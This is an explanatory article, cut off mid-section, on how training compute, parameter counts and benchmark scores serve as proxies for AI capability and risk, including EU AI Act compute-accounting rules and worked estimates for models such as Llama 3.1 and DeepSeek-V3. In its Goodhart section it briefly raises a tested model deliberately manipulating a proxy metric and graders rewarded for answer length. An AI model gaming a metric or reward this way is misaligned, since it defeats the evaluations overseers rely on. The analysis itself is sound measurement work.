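# Compute, parameter counts and benchmark scores as measures of AI size and risk

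## What makes a measure of AI size valid

AI developers, researchers and regulators mostly describe the size of an AI model with three measures: the computation used to train it, its number of adjustable values (parameters), and its scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Companies advertise with these numbers, researchers use them to track progress, and European Union legislators have tied legal duties to training computation.

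Compute, parameter counts and benchmark scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about but can't easily measure. A buyer wants to know what a model can do, and a regulator wants to know what harm it could cause. Psychologists and economists developed many of the tools for judging how far to trust a proxy long before large AI models existed.

### Basic terms

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called the architecture. Training gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs fit the training data better. In "mixture-of-experts" designs, the model uses only a fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process a given piece of text.

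Language models read and write in tokens, each about the length of a short word. Training begins with pre-training, a long run over general data in which the model learns to predict the next token. In post-training, developers refine the model using selected examples, human ratings of its answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Inference is the use of the finished model. Every token the model produces takes some computation, so a model that works at length on a problem before answering costs more to run.

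The unit of that computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps in all of training, though people disagree about which steps to count. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed at which chip makers rate their processors. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Running constantly at that rate, ten thousand A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations, the total above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

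A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved. Strictly, the score describes the model together with its harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools and sets the number of attempts during the test.

### From size to harm

The argument for tracking a model's size is that size is linked to risk. Heim and Koessler set out the links for training compute. For a given design, more compute lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting data. Researchers have found this pattern often enough to call it a scaling law. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, which raises risk, meaning the combined probability and severity of a harm. A more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and can do more damage if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. People also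 use it more widely and rely on it more, so its ordinary failures do more harm.

Parameter counts and compute both measure inputs, at the start of this chain. Benchmark scores sample capability, which is in the middle. None of these measures the risk at the end of the chain.

Error can enter at each link from inputs to capability, and from capability to scores or harm. Two models with the same pre-training compute may differ widely in capability because methods differ. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A benchmark score reflects only the tasks the benchmark covers. Harm also depends on facts that a count of operations doesn't measure, such as how many people want to cause damage, what skills they have, and how well institutions can absorb an attack or a failure. Heim and Koessler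 defend the use of compute in regulation, but still call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

Compute can predict harm poorly even if it correlates fairly strongly with capability and capability correlates fairly strongly with harm. As an invented example, suppose the first correlation is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, both relations are linear, and compute affects harm only through capability. Compute then has a correlation of 0.48 with harm (0.8 × 0.6) and accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in harm.

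A failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. If a very large model turns out to be harmless, perhaps its size never produced capability, or perhaps it was capable but nobody with bad intentions got access to it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a prediction in psychological testing tests every step of the inference behind it, so any step may be wrong when the prediction fails.

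### Validity belongs to a use

Psychologists in the 1950s faced a problem much like that of AI measurement now. They had tests for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, but no agreed standard to check the tests against. Cronbach and Meehl call such a postulated trait a construct. In their example, a test, X, correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. If X measures anxiety, it should also agree with fellow students' ratings of how tense a person is. A negligible correlation with social class and career aims would count against the ambition interpretation. Likewise, the claim that scores on a set of mathematics problems measure "reasoning"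 is larger than the claim that they predict scores on another set, and it needs evidence of its own.

Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support some inferences but not others. Messick made this idea the centre of a general theory of validity, which he published in 1989 and restated in 1995 in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He defined validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations of a score and the actions based on it. He said that scores can describe objects and institutions as well as persons, so the theory applies to AI models without modification.

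Whether training compute is a valid measure depends on what it is supposed to measure and for which decision. Multiplying the number of operations by the energy a chip needs for each, then adding an allowance for cooling and idle time, gives a decent estimate of the electricity a training run used. The same operation count is nearly useless for predicting whether someone will use the model for fraudulent emails, because a fairly small model can also write fluent emails, and the outcome depends on who has access and what they want.

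Messick described two ways a score can go wrong, and held that both occur in every assessment. The test may be too narrow and leave out parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as when a benchmark of short coding puzzles is used to measure software engineering as a whole. Or something outside the construct may affect the score (construct-irrelevant variance). Hard reading passages in a history exam lower the scores of pupils who know history but read poorly. Familiarity with a text raises some candidates' scores, just as having the test questions in its training data raises an AI model's score. What counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the construct if the test is meant to measure mathematical competence more broadly. Similarly, whether skill with a web browser is irrelevant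 in a test of an AI model's knowledge of chemistry depends on whether the tester cares about what the model knows or what a person could do with it.

Predictors of harm are also hard to validate, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to check them against. Researchers instead use expert ratings or stand-in tests, which may be no better than the measure being checked. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a man as rigid partly because the man straightened a crooked desk blotter. A test that disagrees with this rating has not clearly failed. A poor criterion can still help researchers build a better one if they keep gathering evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, then made it the standard because it proved much more regular than that sense.

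Researchers disagree about how much the concept of validity should cover. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, included the social effects of a test, using a matrix that crossed two functions of testing, interpretation and use, with two kinds of justification, evidence and consequences. Shepard (2016), writing in a debate that also included a narrower, technical definition, agreed that validation should serve particular uses but called the matrix a mistake because it separated things that belong together. The choice of definition matters if, for example, a rule on training compute leads developers to shift their spending to stages that nobody counts. Under a narrow definition, the measure is as valid as before and the policy is at fault, whereas under Messick's, the shift is evidence about what the measure means once people use it for that purpose. Messick's definition better suits a measure that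 carries legal duties.

### Reliability and the two kinds of mistake

Validity differs from reliability. A measure is reliable if repeating the procedure, or having another competent person do it, gives nearly the same result. Parameter counts are extremely reliable, since anyone with the model's files can count and reach the same total, but this is not evidence that the count tracks danger. Benchmark scores are less reliable, because many models generate text partly at random and a second run may give a different score. Averaging over many runs corrects for this, but not for a test that samples the wrong tasks. Evidence of validity has to come from agreement between independent methods, for instance between a benchmark score and what skilled people can do with the model in practice.

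Many decisions about AI depend on whether a model is above a threshold on some measure. A false positive is a harmless model above the threshold, and a false negative is a dangerous one below it. Heim and Koessler expect compute thresholds to produce both errors, because some high-compute models may pose minimal concern and some low-compute ones significant risk. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a better measure.

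Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and that a line on some measure catches 8 of them along with 20 of the 190 harmless ones. Of the 28 models above the line, 20 are false positives, even though nearly nine in ten of the harmless models fall below it. The line could be well worth using to choose models for closer examination, but it would be hard to defend as grounds for a ban. The 2 dangerous models it missed would matter a great deal if there were no other way of catching them.

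### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways to fail

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

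Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, schools paid outside firms according to pupils' gains on achievement tests, and the firms taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed how much the pupils had learned, and the teaching also got worse.

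*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms that "Goodhart's law" covers. In the paper's set-up, a regulator, meaning anyone who uses a metric to guide decisions, has a goal G that it cannot see and a metric M that it can. The regulator keeps whatever scores above a cut-off on M.

Random error alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a metric M equals the goal G plus random error, the cases with the highest M have, on average, both high G and errors in their favor. A buyer who picks the top scorer among fifty models on one benchmark should therefore expect it to do somewhat worse on the next. If the goal and the error are normally distributed, a case that lies m above average on the metric is expected to lie only m × V_G / (V_G + V_E) above average on the goal, where V_G is the variance of the goal and V_E that of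 the error. If the two variances are equal, the expected lead on the goal is half the lead on the metric.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four to beat, because one can use Bayes's rule to mark extreme scores down in advance. The two statements are compatible because marking scores down corrects the estimate but cannot identify the better model that ranked second because of noise.

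It also assumes that large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation with other kinds of error. With normally distributed error, the law stays weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, and the correlation between metric and goal becomes negative among the top values of M. Benchmarks could plausibly behave this way if most scoring errors are small but leaked questions occasionally lift a mediocre model to the top of the rankings.

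Extremal Goodhart occurs when people use a measure outside the range in which they checked its relationship to what they care about. A forecaster who learned how capability rises with parameter count from models of one to seventy billion parameters has little reason to expect the same curve at ten trillion. The curve may fail because a simplified formula omits terms that become large outside that range, or because the underlying relationship really changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Similarly, a benchmark on which every strong model scores close to 100% can no longer measure further gains.

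Causal Goodhart occurs only when the regulator intervenes as well as selects. If big models are capable mainly because the firms that can afford them also have better data and engineers, then adding parameters alone raises the count but barely changes capability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a small-scale example. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long, an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and training against that grader then produces longer answers of the same quality.

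Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. A developer who knows that a regulator counts training operations can stop just below the threshold and make up the difference by distillation, which means training the model on a stronger model's outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a metric they happen to know about from agents who act because the regulator offered a reward. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The model being tested could also be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

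### Drift without gaming

A proxy can also become less valid over time when nobody is optimising for it. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimisation causes the collapse, so this kind of drift falls outside all four of their variants. The main example is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler insist that this is a gradual advance in technique and not circumvention, but it still means that a fixed number of operations corresponds to a more capable model each year. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, allowed for such change in general terms by treating validity as a matter of degree that later findings can strengthen or undo.

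Better methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold pose little danger, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers smaller and poorer developers. The risk from a given capability can also change without any change to the model, because society's defences may improve or the number of people willing to attack may grow.

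Drift and strategic response need different remedies. Drift calls for new data and a revised number, while strategic response calls for audits, secret test questions, or a measure that is harder to manipulate. Outsiders cannot always tell the two apart. Drift should change the relation between the measure and what it is meant to track for all developers, including those with no stake in the threshold. Strategic response should leave traces, such as a cluster of models just below a threshold or gains on a public test that do not appear on a private one. But a developer may adopt a more efficient training method only because computing is expensive, and end up below the threshold as a result. A regulator who mistakes this for evasion will look for wrongdoing instead of updating the threshold.

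## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting them one by one. They base the estimate either on the model's design and the amount of training data, or on the number of chips and how long they ran. Outsiders who have these figures can make the same estimate.

### Counting from the model's design

The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

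where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how the prediction error depends on each parameter and on the incoming number, the latter so that it can continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each of these takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes four more.

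*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so the formula gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to earlier ones. In a standard design, this work adds a fraction of about L / (12 × d) to the formula's result, where L is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. Llama's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4% on the 8,192-token texts that made up most of its training, and about two-thirds on the 131,072-token texts of a later stage. The long texts made up about 5% of training, according to Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues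 (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The weighted average is then about 7%, which fits the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP they report from a more detailed calculation.

The correction is small for Llama but would be large for a model trained mostly on very long texts. The annex on estimating compute in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restricts the formula to "large" dense models, which it defines as those with many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. This looks like a slip, because even for 131,072-token texts the threshold would be only about 11,000 parameters. The relevant comparison is between one-twelfth of the number of tokens and the model's width.

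### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved). Utilisation is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips at a time and reports 380 to 430 trillion operations per second from each, or 38% to 43% of peak speed.

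Meta's model card, the fact sheet published with the model, puts the training of the 405B model at 30.84 million chip-hours. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format behind Meta's utilisation figures. At 40% utilisation:

30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16,384 chips would need 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations given by the formula. The chip-hours on the model card amount to 78 days, which at the same rate implies 16% more operations. Attention calculations, interruptions and later stages of training could account for the extra days.

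The two methods are not fully independent. NVIDIA's formula for utilisation divides the number of operations that the model's design requires by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Anyone who uses a developer's utilisation figure in the second method is therefore reusing part of the first estimate, and the chip-hours are the main new evidence. Outsiders who lack the utilisation figure have to guess it. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which is more than Meta achieved.

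Erben and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission lets providers choose any method, so long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and a provider reports the lower one when the higher one is correct, the true figure is 40% above the reported estimate, which is outside that margin.

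### Active parameters and DeepSeek-V3

The choice of N matters much more for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company of the same name, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct count is

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The same formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP when total parameters are used instead of active ones. That is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the figure for active parameters is a third of it.

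This mistake is easy to make with the Commission's annex, which defines the parameter term in the formula as the total number of parameters. That is correct for the dense models the formula is meant for, but the annex gives no matching formula for mixture-of-experts models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses active parameters to estimate the compute of other developers' models, including Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP when calculated with active parameters. Using total parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and again wrongly put the model over the threshold.

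Comparing the counts with chip-hours reveals the error. DeepSeek's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a plausible 35% of the BF16 peak. The wrong count would require about 6,200 trillion per second, more than three times the chip's peak even in FP8, an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast as BF16.

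In the chip method, the peak speed and the utilisation have to refer to the same number format. DeepSeek did much of its training in FP8, and the same 340 trillion operations per second are 35% of the BF16 peak but only 17% of the FP8 peak. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation would get 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the BF16 peak and 7.6 × 10^24 with the FP8 peak.

### What belongs in the total

The compute used to pre-train a model on a fixed body of text is easy to count, and nobody disputes that it belongs in the total. People disagree about whether to include compute that shapes the model indirectly.

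The AI Act refers to cumulative training compute, and a recital (an explanatory note before the articles) mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published an earlier set of rules in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024). Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test than the Commission's. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

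| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Count generation, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | No rule | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Teacher models | Leave out their training | No rule | Leave out training of a fixed teacher, count running it |
| Reward models | Leave out their training | No rule | Same as for teachers, but count training if the two models train each other |
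| Reinforcement-learning attempts | Count, under the general rule | No rule | Count |
| Discarded runs and experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Number precision | Count all operations equally | Count all operations equally | Count the operations performed, and match the chip's peak speed to the format |
| Models built from other models | Add the compute behind all the combined weights | Add all of it if the parts are then trained together | Depends on the method of combination |
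| Tolerance | 30% of the reported estimate | Approximations totalling under 5% | Minor operations totalling under 20% |

**Synthetic data** is training material that another model wrote. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The compute used to generate publicly available data does not count, since a provider may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data because it resembles an ordinary dataset and auditors can't easily tell which model wrote it, though they concede that the recital supports counting it.

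Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data changes the total for Microsoft's phi-4. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, reports that generating phi-4's synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example, and a 25% difference matters only for models near a threshold. But suppose a developer spent 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 25% on generating private data. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. If the developer published the data, the same model's total would be 8.5 × 10^24.

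Compute is harder to count when a model learns from a **teacher model**. This process, called distillation, uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce outputs, and to train the student on those outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's training leaves out nearly all the compute used to produce it.

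There are good reasons to exclude the compute used to train a teacher model. A teacher may have many students, and adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations many times. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's compute passes into a student. A developer who gets the teacher's outputs through a paid online service also usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it. Counting the compute used to run the teacher is easier to defend, because that compute is used for one particular student.

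Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train them. Epoch AI objects that the quality of these scores directly affects what the main model learns. It reports that OpenAI's researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to reward models and a "universal verifier". This is a fair objection to using the total as a measure of capability, but it doesn't settle how to divide the compute for a reward model that serves several projects.

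**Reinforcement-learning attempts**, often called rollouts, take computation to generate as well as to learn from. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter, while training on it takes 6. Suppose a model generates ten attempts of equal length at each problem and trains only on the best. For every token in the chosen attempt, generation takes 20 operations per active parameter and training takes 6. The standard formula, applied to the tokens the model trained on, would count less than a quarter of these operations.

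Parameter updates can account for a much smaller share of training compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go through games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, because the system searched through many possible continuations, and learning from that move took about 10^11. Search therefore used about 540 times as much compute as the parameter updates. Erben and colleagues count the search compute because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The Commission does not mention generating such training games, known as rollouts, by name, but rollouts clearly contribute to capability and resemble the private synthetic data that it does count.

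At the other extreme, they estimate that one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. They would exempt this stage as a minor operation, although they warn that post-training can change capabilities that matter for risk even when it uses little compute.

All three exclude **discarded runs**, the many small or partial models that developers train to test ideas before the main run. The Frontier Model Forum leaves them out because their information does not enter the final model, and the Commission leaves out compute that helps only through lessons people learn from it. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data don't count for the same reason. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100, but doesn't have to count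 any of it if they abandon the experiment and keep no samples.

To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave these repeated operations out of the count because they add nothing to capability. They also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The Frontier Model Forum argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations, and Erben and colleagues say that models trained in 32-bit arithmetic are only marginally better than models trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

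Equal weighting may be harder to defend at very low precision. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with far simpler operations on one-bit values. Weighting these operations by the energy they use would lower the multiplier in the formula from 6 to about 0.16. The choice of weighting could therefore change the total nearly fortyfold, more than the mistake over DeepSeek-V3's parameters does.

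The rules also differ for **models built from other models**. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses them as the starting parts of one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would add the compute behind all ten models, which gives 10^26 FLOP plus any further training. The Frontier Model Forum would reach the same total if the developer then trained the parts together. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest part, or 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not usually add their capabilities together. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

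### The six-million-dollar figure

What a count includes matters just as much when the unit is dollars. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which press coverage often rounded to $6 million and compared with the far larger sums that American companies spend on AI. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

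The report says this covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. A rental price also differs from the cost of owning the equipment. DeepSeek describes a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each, not counting buildings or staff. Post-training included distilling reasoning ability from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours recorded for that stage are very unlikely to include the training of R1.

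The figure is still a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the final run on rented chips, for someone who already had the recipe, the data and the teacher model. It can be compared with the same estimate for other models. At $2 an hour, for example, the 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much. Comparing DeepSeek's figure with another company's yearly spending on research and chips exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because that spending covers more than a final training run.

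### Checking a developer's figure

When a developer publishes a model's size and the number of training tokens, anyone can use the formula to estimate its training compute. *UberWeb* does this for thirteen models from other developers. Such estimates mostly cover pre-training. Epoch AI, whose estimates are widely used by researchers and policymakers, adds post-training where it can but leaves out side work such as generating synthetic data. Its totals therefore cover less than the Commission asks for, so a model that Epoch AI places just below 10^25 FLOP could exceed that threshold under EU rules.

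Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the estimate from the formula with the one from chip-hours, and treat an implausible gap, of more than about tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. But a gap that large can have an innocent cause, so it is a good reason to ask the developer how the chips were used. The Commission's annex estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed "Model H", which has one billion parameters and was trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. This is probably Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta has reported the same number of chip-hours. *UberWeb* uses the formula to estimate 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama 3.2 1B, a twelfth as much. Meta distilled the model from larger Llama models, so much of the chip time may have been spent running those larger models, which the formula does not cover.

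Regulators could also look for models that perform much better than expected for their declared compute, or estimate chip-hours from the energy a training run used. Both checks are too rough to show that a developer has understated its compute by, say, 30%.

Cloud providers have better evidence because they already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, for billing and maintenance. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks would suggest a large training run. A provider could confirm an upper limit on the compute a customer used. It would be much harder to tell how the customer divided that compute between the final model, discarded experiments and running finished models, and the accounting rules depend on those distinctions.

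There are also practical obstacles. A developer could divide its work among several cloud providers, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to compel disclosure. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their BF16 speed. Researchers have proposed chips that keep tamper-resistant logs of their own activity, but Erben and colleagues say the necessary technology does not exist yet.

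Developers vary in how much they disclose about training compute. In 2024, Meta published the parameters, tokens, operations, chips and utilisation for its largest Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek published nearly as much for V3. A year later, Erben and colleagues still described compute reporting as unusual. They wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of new reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute, and that they had relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Also in 2025, Epoch AI called its estimates of the training compute for OpenAI's reasoning models speculative, and was not certain which base model OpenAI had used for o1. In early 2026, *UberWeb* could still find sizes and token counts for recent open models such as Trinity Large, but those figures are not enough to apply the Commission's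 full definition.

The AI Act gives regulators access to information the public doesn't see. Providers must document the compute, training time and energy used for their general-purpose models and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also notify the Commission when a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, or within two weeks of learning that it will. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

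## How well training compute predicts capability

Training compute predicts capability fairly well when models differ greatly in how much they used, but poorly when they used similar amounts. Comparisons between models from different years also need a correction for algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of that reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

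### How loss falls with compute

The best-established link is between compute and loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from a finite model and finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

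Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer can use the loss formula to find the best split of a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. With that split, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above E, and halving the loss above E takes about 90 times the compute. For comparison, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, an increase of about 70 times at each step.

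Dividing compute badly between parameters and training tokens wastes some of it. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their result, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The difference is only 0.05, but with the best split a developer could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about a quarter of its compute.

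Developers also deliberately depart from the best split between model size and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users may train it on far more text than the ratio suggests. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in loss even when the data and methods are the same.

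The formula is less reliable as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs grew. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to divide a compute budget, which only requires the formula to rank the options correctly. A regulator trying to predict the results of a run ten times larger than any before it would have to extrapolate far beyond existing runs, where the formula is least accurate.

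### From loss to performance on tasks

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not give the score on any particular task, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with, say, solving an equation. Steady progress can also look like a jump on tasks with many steps. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 98% raises its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 67%.

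Small training runs show that the link between compute and capability is uneven. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scored ten kinds of model on eleven benchmarks, at training budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Average accuracy rose clearly with compute on eight of them. It stayed at chance on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to (50.8% at the largest budget, where guessing gives 50%). It fell on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It rose on COPA, but COPA has only 100 questions and a standard error of 4.8 points, so the researchers dropped it along with the other two. Their largest budget was 100,000 times smaller than the EU's threshold, and today's models do well on WinoGrande. Scores on a benchmark may therefore show no progress over a wide range of compute and then improve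 greatly as compute increases further.

Capability tracks training compute much more closely within one family of models. The 2025 paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but share nearly the same data and methods. It measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the top. Regulators, however, have to compare models from different developers, whose data and methods differ.

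### Scores and compute across developers

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then regressed the log-odds of each model's score, ln(score / (1 − score)), on its compute, release period and developer.

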